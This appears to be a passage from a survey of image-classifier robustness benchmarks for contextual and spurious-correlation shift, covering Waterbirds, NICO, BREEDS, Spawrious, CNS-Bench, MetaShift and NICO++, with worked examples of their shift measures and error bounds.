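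Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs also showed the tube that doctors insert as treatment. A model that relies on the tube will do well on similar images from another hospital but miss untreated patients, the ones a diagnosis would help. The article also reports the researchers' advice not to average results across datasets. In DomainBed, IRM with the oracle gained 9.9 points over ERM on Colored MNIST, the one dataset designed around a reversed correlation, but lost 13.3 on DomainNet, so its overall average was lower than ERM's and hid the gain.

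Many researchers instead take the linear trend as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. This interpretation is somewhat persuasive for WILDS, whose hospitals, cameras and regions were chosen for their realism. If more accurate models also do better at new hospitals, someone deploying a model at one has good reason to use ERM. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a benchmark is for. A benchmark can be a fair sample of ordinary deployments and still provide little evidence about the rare case in which the usual background is missing.

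In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the trend can also result from pooling dissimilar images. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set. The images in each subset also shared recognisable content. Such a search will usually find a few images by chance, so the size and coherence of the subsets matter more than their existence. If the pattern holds for models not used in the search, existing test sets already contain images on which relying on context lowers accuracy, but the overall average does not show this.

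## Early tests with labelled contexts, and their later forms

To test whether a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, researchers need pictures of the same class in different settings, with each setting labelled. Most photo collections lack these labels and contain few unusual combinations, such as ducks in a forest. From 2019, researchers pasted objects onto new backgrounds, searched the web for suitable pictures, or selected them from collections that already had detailed labels. More recently, they have generated pictures with AI image models.

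### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from bird photographs that come with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so the background doesn't help predict the label.

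With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. The average was so high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the test groups by their shares of the training set. The validation set is balanced like the test set, which makes tuning easier than it would usually be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier if the validation set had the same skew as the training data.

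Pasting lets researchers set the size of each group exactly, but the results are not real photographs. The light on the bird may not match the scene, and a duck can end up in mid-air among bamboo. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the background from the effect of the pasting. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that estimates an object's outline. For one test set, they pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class. For the other, they used a background from a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain the same kind of composites, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much misleading backgrounds affect accuracy.

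| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only, object removed | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the first network, pasting an object onto another background from its own class lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and random backgrounds lowered it by a further 6.0. Comparing the random composites with the original photographs would have shown a drop of 19.9 points, more than three times the background gap of 6.0. It is unclear why the network trained on the nine classes depends more on the background. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures barely changed it.

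More accurate networks had smaller gaps. The gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks and between 6.0 and 8.7 points for the three most accurate. The more accurate networks also tended to do better on the background-only pictures, so they had learned more about backgrounds even though misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead. The most misleading insect background caused the same error for 52% of the objects that were not insects. Few pictures in ordinary use would have such misleading backgrounds.

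The researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, but the background-only pictures still have a visible patch where the object used to be. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on these pictures, compared with 11% for guessing, probably because the patch shows how large the object was.

### Searching for chosen contexts

In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) used real photographs of each combination of class and context instead of composites. Their dataset, NICO, covers ten kinds of animal and nine kinds of vehicle. For each class, they found the tags that most often accompany it in a large collection of tagged photographs, dropped tags that went with only a few classes, and chose contexts from the rest by hand. They then searched Google and Bing for each class with each of its contexts and kept the pictures that matched both.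 This produced nearly 25,000 photographs across 188 combinations, with nine or ten contexts per class. Two larger collections, MetaShift and NICO++, came later.

Searching makes rare combinations easier to find, but the size of each set depends on the search rather than on how common the combination is. NICO has 280 photographs of dogs on beaches, 158 of dogs on grass and 87 of dogs in streets. The contexts also overlap. "Running" and "on beach" are separate contexts for dogs, although a dog can run on a beach. Three of the contexts for bears are colours, and moving from "black" to "white" usually changes the species, because most white bears are polar bears. He and colleagues planned to make the contexts more independent of one another.

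With labelled contexts, researchers can include every context in both the training and test sets but in different proportions, or leave some contexts out of training. In the harshest experiment reported for NICO, a small network learned the nine vehicle classes from seven contexts per class and was tested on the other three. It scored 37.1% when the training contexts were equally common and 33.7% when one was five times as common as the others. On a random split of the vehicle photographs, the same kind of network scored 63.0%.

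He and colleagues also proposed a number for the size of a shift, the NI index. For a given class, let m(train) and m(test) be the average features that a network computes for the training and test images, and let σ be the standard deviation of each feature over all of them:

NI = ‖(m(train) − m(test)) / σ‖

The index is zero when the two averages are equal and grows as they move apart. In small datasets drawn from ImageNet, classes with a higher index also had higher test error, with a correlation of 0.95. In NICO, the index rose as the researchers made the contexts in the two sets less alike.

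However, the index measures more than the change of context. On the random split of the vehicles, where the contexts should differ only by chance, it was 3.20, compared with 4.44 to 4.90 in the harshest experiment. The features came from a network trained on the training images, and networks often respond differently to images they were trained on. That difference could raise both the index and the test error, which would explain part of the correlation between them.

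### Changing the subclass instead

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses existing ImageNet photographs. ImageNet's narrow classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, so a program can merge them into broader classes and use different subclasses for training and testing. In one task, the training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The researchers first had to correct the hierarchy, because WordNet groups words by meaning rather than appearance. For example, it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings".

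BREEDS changes the object rather than its surroundings, so it does not directly test contextual shift. Santurkar and colleagues call the change a subpopulation shift, but it is closer to domain generalisation because the test subclasses are absent from training. The surroundings may also change with the subclass. The training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, while the test bears are polar and brown bears, so ice and snow are probably much more common in the test photographs.

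A large drop in accuracy might just mean that the new subclasses have too little in common with the old ones. To check this, the researchers gave the task to crowdworkers. Each person saw 20 training photographs from each of two groups, then sorted 12 new photographs into the groups. The researchers hid the groups' names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about, say, dogs. People's accuracy fell only slightly when the new photographs showed unfamiliar subclasses, and on two of the four tasks the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

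On the full 17-way task with living things, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.4% on the old subclasses to 58.2% on new ones. Retraining only its last layer on labelled photographs of the new subclasses raised accuracy on them to 86.0%. The network had therefore already learned most of the features it needed, but was combining them in a way that suited only the old subclasses.

BREEDS also provides some evidence on whether training with corruptions helps with other kinds of shift. When Santurkar and colleagues added Gaussian noise, one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, to the training images of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on the new subclasses fell from 58.2% to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by about as much. Erasing random blocks of the training images raised accuracy on the new subclasses to 59.6%, a gain within the margin of error. The researchers did not tune these methods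 thoroughly, so weaker noise might do less harm.

### Finding unusual contexts in existing photographs

Madras and Zemel looked for unusual contexts in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined every labelled object. A companion set, COCO-Stuff, adds outlines for things without a fixed shape, such as grass, sky and road. The classifier must decide whether a picture contains a particular object, such as a car. A hard positive shows the object in an unusual context, and a hard negative shows the usual context without the object.

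Their first criterion uses the areas of the outlines. For an object Y and a possible context cue C, they calculate

A(C, Y) = average of [area of C − area of Y] over training pictures that contain Y

C counts as a context cue for Y if A is above 0.05, where 1 is the whole picture. Cues found this way include road for cars, grass for cows and dining tables for bowls. Size matters because a network can usually detect large things more easily than small ones. A picture of a car is a hard positive if all of the car's cues are missing or small, as in one picture of a toy car on a living-room shelf. A picture without a car is a hard negative if at least one of the car's cues is large.

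The second criterion uses the gist of the scene. Each COCO picture has five captions written by people, and a language model turns each caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Madras and Zemel averaged the five lists for each picture and compared the result with the average for all training pictures that contain the object. A picture with the object is a hard positive if it is unlike that average, and a picture without the object is a hard negative if it is close to it. This criterion can capture a whole scene, but it depends on what people chose to mention, which might be a giraffe but not the cows behind it.

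The researchers kept the 12 objects for which an ordinarily trained network's loss rose most on the hard cases chosen by the first criterion. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random picture with the object above a random picture without it. Ordinary training averaged 0.865 on the hard cases from the first criterion and 0.826 on those from the second. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group, averaged 0.911 and 0.849. These gains of 0.046 and 0.023 are much smaller than its gain of 0.238 on Waterbirds.

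The groups that GroupDRO used may explain the difference. Madras and Zemel grouped the COCO pictures by whether they contained the object and whether they contained its strongest context cue. Such groups describe the shift completely in Waterbirds, but in COCO they describe it only partly under the first criterion and even less under the second. A test made by pasting may therefore overstate how much these methods help with real photographs. The researchers chose the 12 objects because ordinary training did badly on them, so the gains may be smaller for other objects.

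Mining annotations provides real photographs with little extra work, but only where someone has already outlined and labelled the objects. It also finds only the unusual contexts that the criterion describes. Madras and Zemel acknowledge that people will still have to find some cases by looking through images.

### Generating pictures of chosen combinations

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written description. Researchers can use one to show any object against any background in a picture that looks like a photograph. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, mountain and beach. The pictures also vary in the dog's fur and pose and the time of day.

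Spawrious links breed and background in two ways. In the one-to-one tests, each breed has its own usual background. In the easiest of these tests, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training set are in a desert and 97% of the labradors are on dirt. In the other part, both figures are 87%. The remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the labradors are in the desert, so a network that relies on the background will confuse the two breeds.

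In the many-to-many tests, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt and in the jungle during training, while labradors and corgis appear only in snow and on beaches. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. Each background narrows the choice to two breeds during training, but in the test set those are always the wrong two.

Every method that Lynch and colleagues tested classified 98% to 99% of new pictures correctly when the backgrounds matched those in training. When the backgrounds changed, a ResNet-50 averaged 70.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 77.5% with CORAL, which matches feature statistics across the parts of the training set. The researchers labelled combinations easy, medium or hard according to an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy, so the low scores on the hard tests partly result from that choice.

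### Adjustable severity in CNS-Bench

A written description can ask for snow, but it gives little control over how much. It may also produce a different animal in a different pose, in which case the picture has no clean twin as it would in ImageNet-C. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, solved most of this problem by adding a slider to the diffusion model. With θ as the model's own numbers, they train a small set of extra numbers, Δ, that moves the pictures from, say, "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". To make a picture, they use

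θ + s × Δ

where s is the severity. At s = 0 the picture shows a fox without added snow, and higher values usually add more. They switch the slider off for the first quarter of the steps, when the diffusion model settles the layout, so the fox mostly keeps its shape and position as the snow builds up.

The benchmark has 192,168 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes at six severities from 0 to 2.5. Six of its 14 shifts are weather conditions such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and the other eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. It covers only part of what context means, because none of the shifts place an object in a different setting, such as a beach instead of a kitchen.

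Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of four of them, averaged over all the shifts.

| Classifier | No shift | Severity 1 | Severity 1.5 | Severity 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 91% | 89% | 85% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer network trained on ImageNet | 93% | 92% | 89% | 79% |
| CLIP (large), trained on captioned web images | 87% | 87% | 86% | 82% |
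| DINOv2 (large), trained on unlabelled images | 92% | 91% or 92% | 91% | 86% |

ResNet-50 is more accurate than CLIP up to severity 1 and less accurate from 1.5 on, so a test at a single severity could rank either one first. The ranking also depends on the kind of shift. Dünkel and colleagues record each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets it wrong. In snow, failures increase gradually, but in the cartoon style many occur at about severity 1.5. The researchers suggest that some classifiers may then start to answer "comic book", another ImageNet class, an answer that is arguably not a mistake.

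### Checking generated pictures

A diffusion model sometimes fails to follow part of its prompt, so a picture may not match its label. For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues used a second model to caption each picture and kept only those whose captions contained the important words, such as "dog". This removes pictures without a dog but may keep a picture labelled "corgi" that looks more like a dachshund. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which uses Spawrious to test a new training method, reports that a program for outlining objects found a dog in more than 99.9% of the pictures. This is good evidence that the pictures show dogs, but not that the breeds are correct.

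The problem is greater in CNS-Bench, because a strong slider can make the object unrecognisable. Dünkel and colleagues run four automatic checks on each picture and discard any that fails at least two. Two checks use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches a description of the class, with and without the shift. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to measure how similar the picture is to its unshifted version.

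On pictures that people had labelled, the four checks removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of those that did. An earlier method based only on CLIP and the description removed 90% and 36% respectively. Losing so many good pictures makes a benchmark too easy, because the pictures removed by mistake tend to be the hard ones. People looked at 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark and found three that did not show the class. However, the results may favour CLIP and DINOv2, since these models helped decide which pictures to keep.

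It is harder to establish that generated images are realistic. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that includes real pictures of objects in bad weather. The model scored 68.4% on the real weather pictures but about 95% on generated ones up to severity 1.5, and it was still more accurate on generated pictures at the highest severity. The researchers think the real photographs are harder to classify because they also differ in quality, size and noise. The generated weather could also be milder. People could clearly see the intended shift in only 24% of the generated pictures at severity 1, compared with 84% at severity 2.5.

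The evidence for the style shifts is more encouraging. Further training on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and generated pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the real artworks in ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, though its accuracy on ImageNet itself fell by two percentage points. The generated pictures therefore share some useful features with real artworks, but a diffusion model also reproduces biases from its training data. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a classifier's failure to the intended shift alone.

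### How the sources of test pictures compare

Researchers can isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy more easily with corruptions and pasted objects, but photographs give a better estimate of accuracy in use.

| Source | Realism | Control of severity | Paired images | Label certainty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Varies; the scene stays the same | Five fixed levels | Yes, exact | High unless the damage hides the object | Very low |
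| Pasted contexts (Waterbirds, backgrounds challenge) | Low; edges, light and scale may not match | Exact choice of background and group sizes, but no scale of severity | Possible, with the same object on several backgrounds | High if the cut-out is good | Low if outlines exist; some checking by hand |
| Generated contexts (Spawrious, CNS-Bench) | Often close to a photograph, with the image model's biases | Group sizes in Spawrious; an adjustable slider in CNS-Bench | No in Spawrious; approximate in CNS-Bench | About 1% wrong in CNS-Bench after filtering | About 2,350 hours of graphics-processor time for CNS-Bench |
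| Photographed contexts (NICO, COCO) | Full | Only through the choice and proportions of contexts | No | High for objects that people have checked; lower for overlapping contexts | High for new collections; low when labels already exist |

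## MetaShift and NICO++: large sets of photographs with measured shifts

The first NICO had only 188 combinations of class and context, and its index of shift depended partly on the network used to compute it. Two larger collections of real photographs followed in 2022. MetaShift sorts an existing, heavily tagged collection into thousands of overlapping subsets and calculates the distance between contexts from the tags alone. NICO++ collects new photographs, with the same ten contexts for every class, and uses trained networks to measure how much the contexts differ.

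### From tags to subsets

Liang and Zou (2022) built *MetaShift* from a cleaned version of Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators tagged the objects in each picture. The cleaned version has 113,018 images and 1,702 kinds of object. For each class, a program made a candidate subset for every tag. "Cat with sink", for example, contains every cat photograph that also has the tag "sink". The program then dropped subsets with fewer than 25 images.

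Most contexts in MetaShift are other objects in the photograph. Liang and Zou also used 37 general tags for places and weather, such as "indoor", "ocean" and "rainy", and 114 attributes, including colours and materials. Some attributes describe the object itself, so a shift from orange cats to white ones does not change the surroundings.

MetaShift has 12,868 subsets of 410 classes, with an average of 31.4 subsets per class and 200.4 images per subset. These averages imply about 2.6 million subset entries drawn from 113,018 images, so each image appears in about 23 subsets on average. For example, a photograph of a cat, a sink and a faucet can belong to "cat with sink", "cat with faucet" and, if sinks are also a class, "sink with cat". Because many subsets share photographs, they provide far fewer than 12,868 independent tests.

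The number of subsets depends on the filters. MetaShift's *Getting Started* guide says the released file lists 17,938 candidate subsets, of which 13,543 have more than 25 usable images. That is 675 more than the paper reports. Hugging Face's data loader, *MetaShift Dataset* (2022), adapts code from the original script and also drops any class with five or fewer subsets, a filter that may explain part of the difference.

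### Measuring overlap

Cats with sinks and cats with faucets are nearly the same context, so training on one and testing on the other would be a very mild shift. To identify such pairs, Liang and Zou draw a graph for each class. Every subset is a node, and the weight of the edge between subsets X and Y is their overlap coefficient:

overlap(X, Y) = (number of images in both) / (number of images in the smaller subset)

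Suppose 60 cat photographs show a sink, 40 show a faucet and 30 show both. The formula divides by the size of the smaller subset, so the overlap is 30/40 = 0.75. Dividing by all 70 distinct photographs would give 0.43. A subset of 25 images that lies entirely inside a subset of 500 has an overlap of 1 with it, so a very common tag, such as "wall", could have strong links to many contexts that have little else in common.

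The program removes edges with weights below 0.1. For the smallest subsets, one photograph can determine whether an edge remains. If a subset of 25 images shares three with a larger one, the overlap is 0.12 and the edge stays. With one fewer shared image, the overlap drops to 0.08 and the program removes the edge.

### From overlap to distance

The edge weights alone do not give a distance between subsets that share no images. Cats with faucets and cats with mirrors might never appear in the same photograph, yet both might often appear with sinks. Liang and Zou therefore use spectral embedding, which gives each subset a position so that strongly connected subsets lie close together. With Aᵢⱼ as the edge weight between subsets i and j, and Xᵢ as the list of K coordinates for subset i, it minimises

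Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²

Placing every subset at the same point would reduce this sum to zero, so the method requires each coordinate to average zero over the subsets, and the columns of coordinates to be perpendicular and have length one. The distance d between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their positions.

A chain of three contexts is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose faucet and sink have an overlap of 0.75, sink and mirror also have an overlap of 0.75, and faucet and mirror have none. The solution comes from the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − A, where D lists each node's total edge weight on its diagonal. With the nodes in the order faucet, sink, mirror, the rows of L are

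0.75 × (1, −1, 0)
0.75 × (−1, 2, −1)
0.75 × (0, −1, 1)

The best single coordinate is the eigenvector of L with the smallest positive eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. Here it is (1, 0, −1)/√2, which puts faucet at 0.71, sink at 0 and mirror at −0.71. Neighbours are 0.71 apart, and faucet and mirror, which have no edge between them, are 1.41 apart.

With each edge counted once, the sum for this arrangement is 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. Swapping faucet and sink would put the strongly linked sink and mirror at opposite ends and raise the sum to 0.75 × (0.5 + 2) = 1.875.

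The table shows how the distances change with the overlaps and the length of the chain, again with one coordinate.

| Chain | Overlaps along the chain | Distances between neighbours | Distance between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three contexts | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Three contexts | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Three contexts | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.13, 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Five contexts | 0.75 four times | 0.23, 0.37, 0.37, 0.23 | 1.20 |

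In the third row, faucet and sink move close together and mirror moves away, as they should. Removing weak edges can have a more drastic effect if it splits the graph into two separate pieces. The single coordinate that minimizes the objective then gives all the subsets within each piece the same value, so it no longer shows any differences between them.

### Building a test from the graph

To make the tests harder, Liang and Zou merge similar subsets before choosing which to train and test on. They use the Louvain method, which looks for communities, or groups of nodes with more edges among them than expected by chance. Each subset starts as its own community. The method moves subsets between communities as long as this improves the grouping, then treats each community as a single node and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving.

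The position of a merged subset is the average of its parts' positions, weighted by their sizes. In the third row of the table above, faucet is at −0.47, sink at −0.34 and mirror at 0.81. Merging the 40 faucet images and 60 sink images gives a position of −0.39, which is 1.21 from mirror.

Researchers can then keep the test photographs fixed and vary how far the training contexts are from the test context. Liang and Zou built four such two-way tasks. In the cat-and-dog task, all the test photographs show dogs with shelves, the training photographs of cats always include sofas or beds, and only the training photographs of dogs change.

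| Test photographs | Training contexts for the same class, with distance d |
|---|---|
| 129 of dogs with a shelf | cabinet and bed (0.44); bag and box (0.71); bench and bike (1.12); boat and surfboard (1.43) |
| 161 of trucks with an airplane | cone and fence (0.81); bike and mirror (1.20); flag and tower (1.42); traffic light and dog (1.52) |
| 140 of horses with a barn | dirt and trees (0.44); fence and helmet (0.63); car and wagon (0.89); statue and cart (1.44) |
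| 375 of cups with coffee | knife and tray (0.16); water and cabinet (0.47); computer and lamp (1.03); toilet and box (1.31) |

The same subsets can also produce subpopulation shifts, for example through a change in the share of cats that are outdoors.

Any photograph in both a training and a test subset must be removed from the training set, or the model would be tested on images it has already seen. Removing these photographs may make the actual shift larger than d indicates, especially between contexts with a high overlap. If someone trained on the 60 cats with sinks and tested on the 40 with faucets, removing the 30 shared photographs would leave 30 for training, none with a faucet tag. The graph placed the two contexts close together only because of the photographs that were removed.

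The method works on any collection with several tags per image. Liang and Zou also applied it to COCO, the collection that Madras and Zemel searched for unusual contexts, and obtained 1,321 subsets and one graph for each of the 80 classes. The subsets average 389 images but have a median of 124, so a few very large ones raise the average. For a cat-and-dog task, they had to infer the setting from the objects in each image, counting furniture and kitchen items as signs of "indoor" and vehicles and sports equipment as signs of "outdoor". This rule could mislabel some images, such as an indoor photograph of a cat beside a tennis racket.

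### What the distance leaves out

The distance d is easier to calculate than NICO's index because it does not require training a network. It also matches the difficulty of MetaShift's own tests, since in all four tasks the accuracy of ordinary training fell with every increase in d.

But d depends on which tags occur together, not on what the photographs look like. White sand and snow may look similar behind a dog, but they rarely appear in the same photograph, so d between the two contexts could be large. Shared neighbours partly correct for this. For example, a laptop and a desktop computer might never appear together, but d between them could still be small because both appear with desks. d also leaves out any difference that has no tag, such as the camera angle.

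Missing tags change the distances too. In the example with 60 sinks and 40 faucets, suppose annotators independently overlook a fifth of the sinks and a fifth of the faucets. On average, 48 photographs then have the sink tag, 32 have the faucet tag and 19.2 have both, so the overlap falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Missing tags also make the test less precise, because a training photograph without the tag "shelf" may still show a shelf.

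Liang and Zou reply that such noise can make the tests more realistic. A real collection of photographs of dogs indoors would probably include some taken outdoors, perhaps a fifth. This is a reasonable defence of the test photographs, but it does not make d more accurate. They also acknowledge that MetaShift may inherit biases from Visual Genome, such as annotators labelling people as male by default when the picture does not show their gender.

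### Comparing distances across classes

The method builds a separate graph for each class, so d measures the shift only between subsets of the same class, although Liang and Zou describe it as measuring the shift between any two subsets. It gives a distance between dogs with shelves and dogs with boats, but none between dogs with shelves and cats with sofas. Distances for dogs and horses also come from different graphs, and there are good reasons to doubt that a distance of 1 means the same thing for both.

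The chain examples show two of the problems. First, the distances depend only on the relative strengths of the edges, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the eigenvectors. Three contexts with overlaps of 0.15 therefore have exactly the same distances as three with overlaps of 0.75. Second, the distances depend on the number of subsets. With overlaps of 0.75 throughout, neighbours are 0.71 apart in a chain of three, but the first two contexts in a chain of five are only 0.23 apart. A class with many subsets could have smaller distances because its graph is larger.

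The scale of the published distances is also unclear. With the constraints as written, no two subsets can be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, however many coordinates there are. Four of the 16 distances in the table of tasks are larger than this, up to 1.52, so Liang and Zou must have used a version of the embedding with a different scale. They do not give the number of coordinates, K, which matters because each extra coordinate can only increase the distances.

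The test results support these doubts. At almost the same distance, 1.43 for dogs and 1.44 for horses, an ordinarily trained network recognised 24.0% of the dogs with shelves and 72.9% of the horses with barns. The other class in each task probably explains much of this gap. When the training dogs are with boats and surfboards and the training cats are on sofas and beds, an indoor setting suggests "cat", which is wrong for a dog by a shelf. The training elephants are with fences and rocks, so a barn does not suggest "elephant" as strongly. Because d compares only photographs of the same class, it does not measure whether the new context resembles the usual context of the other class.

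Using d to order training contexts is therefore safest within a single task, where the class, the test photographs and the competing class stay the same. An average over several classes at "d = 1" would combine shifts of unknown relative size.

### How NICO++ was collected

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) built *NICO++* by choosing the contexts first and then searching for photographs of them. The dataset has 80 categories: 40 kinds of animal, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects, such as chairs and umbrellas. Every category appears in ten common contexts: water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim light and darkness. Each context covers several related settings, so "water" includes swimming, pools and rivers.

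Each category also has ten contexts of its own. These include "in gas station", "across bridge" and "without roof" for cars, and "carrying goods" and "with single hump" for camels. As in MetaShift, some contexts describe the object. The contexts for clocks include pocket watches and alarm clocks, and those for flowers include roses and carnations. Testing on a kind of flower absent from training is closer to BREEDS, which changes the subclass, than to a change of surroundings.

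The researchers searched the web with more than 32,000 combinations of category and context, such as "dog sitting on grass", and downloaded over a million images. They kept an image only if two annotators both confirmed its category and context, which left 232,400 images, less than a quarter of the total. Double annotation should make the labels more reliable. It may also remove photographs that are hard to recognise, and in the experiments with ImageNetV2, selecting clearer photographs raised accuracy by more than ten points.

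In the first NICO, each class had its own list of contexts. The common contexts in NICO++ let a researcher train a model on all 80 categories in grass, water and rock and test it on all of them in winter. But each photograph has only one context label, and the ten contexts can overlap. A dog on a lawn at dusk fits "grass", "outdoor" and "dim light". If its label is "grass", a researcher could train a model on it and then test the model on "outdoor" photographs that include many other lawns. MetaShift's graph does record such overlaps.

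The number of photographs also varies widely: there are 886 of dogs in water, but only 50 of computer monitors in water. Monitors have exactly 50 photographs in seven of the ten common contexts, and shrimp have exactly 30 in nine of their ten specific ones. The repeated numbers suggest that the collectors aimed for a set minimum for rare combinations. Accuracy for a single category in one of these contexts is imprecise. With 50 photographs, the standard error is about 7 points at 60% accuracy.

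Some NICO++ experiments use only part of the dataset. The NICO++ code repository links to the data for a competition, the NICO challenge, and its example commands use 60 categories and six common contexts. Scores on that version are not directly comparable with scores on the full 80 categories.

### Measures of covariate shift and concept shift

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure covariate shift (in the images) separately from concept shift (in the labelling rule). They define covariate shift with pairs of classifiers. For any two classifiers h₁ and h₂, one can count how often they give different answers on the training images and how often they do so on the test images. The measure looks for the pair with the largest difference between these rates:

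M_cov = max over h₁, h₂ of |disagreement on training images − disagreement on test images|

If the two sets have the same distribution, every pair disagrees equally often on both, and M_cov is zero. If any classifier is allowed, M_cov equals half the sum of the differences in frequency:

M_cov = ½ Σ |p_train(x) − p_test(x)|

The measure of concept shift is how often f_train, the correct labelling rule in training, and f_test, the correct rule in testing, give different labels to the same image. This rate can differ between the training and test images, so there are two versions of the measure. M_min is the smaller rate and M_max is the larger.

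Suppose 10% of the training photographs and 30% of the test photographs show a dog and a cat together, and nothing else about the mix of images changes. These photographs are labelled "dog" in the training set and "cat" in the test set. The covariate shift is ½ × (|0.10 − 0.30| + |0.90 − 0.70|) = 0.20, M_min is 0.10 and M_max is 0.30.

### Upper and lower bounds on test error

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two measures limit the test error of any classifier:

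test error ≤ training error + M_cov + M_min

test error ≥ M_max − M_cov − training error

The upper bound on a classifier's test error is its training error (the error on new images from the training contexts) plus allowances for the change in images and the change in labels. The lower bound is the smallest test error possible. If the training and test labelling rules differ on many images, a classifier that follows the training rule must get some of the test images wrong, however it was trained.

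Both proofs take two steps. First, moving from the test images to the training images changes a classifier's rate of disagreement with the test rule by at most M_cov, because M_cov is the largest such change for any pair. Second, replacing the test rule with the training rule changes the rate of disagreement by at most the rate at which the two rules differ. The argument requires a loss that is symmetric in its two inputs and satisfies the triangle inequality. The error rate meets both conditions, but the cross-entropy loss that networks usually minimise does not.

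In the example, a classifier that learned the training labels perfectly has a test error between 0.30 − 0.20 = 10% and 0.20 + 0.10 = 30%. It calls all the mixed photographs "dog", so its actual error is 30%, the upper bound. A classifier that called them all "cat" would have a training error of 10% and a test error of zero, the lower bound for that training error.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark combines a large covariate shift with a small concept shift. The test images should look different enough to be difficult, but the labels must stay consistent enough for a model to succeed. This is sensible, though the lower bound gives less support for a large covariate shift than they suggest. A larger M_cov lowers the smallest error the formula allows but also raises the largest, which makes the bounds less informative without making the task easier.

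### Comparison with PACS and DomainNet

Searching every pair of classifiers is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the measures with trained networks. For each dataset, they randomly chose two contexts or styles as the source and two as the target. To estimate covariate shift, they trained two ResNet-50s together from random weights to maximize the difference between how often the networks disagreed on the source and on the target. To estimate concept shift, they trained one network to classify the source images and another to classify the target images, then compared the two on both sets. MNIST-M, which consists of digits blended into patches of photographs, needed smaller networks. The last column shows M_max minus M_cov, the lowest test error the bound allows if the training error is zero.

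| Dataset | M_cov | M_min | M_max | M_max − M_cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.212 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.310 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.267 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.267 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 | 0.224 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | −0.146 |

NICO++ has about as much covariate shift as PACS and DomainNet, since the differences are within the reported variation. Zhang and colleagues infer that changing the background can alter images as much as changing from photographs to sketches or paintings. NICO++ has much less concept shift than the other datasets. M_max − M_cov is negative for NICO++, so the bound rules out no test error, whereas the estimates for PACS seem to rule out any error below 21.2%.

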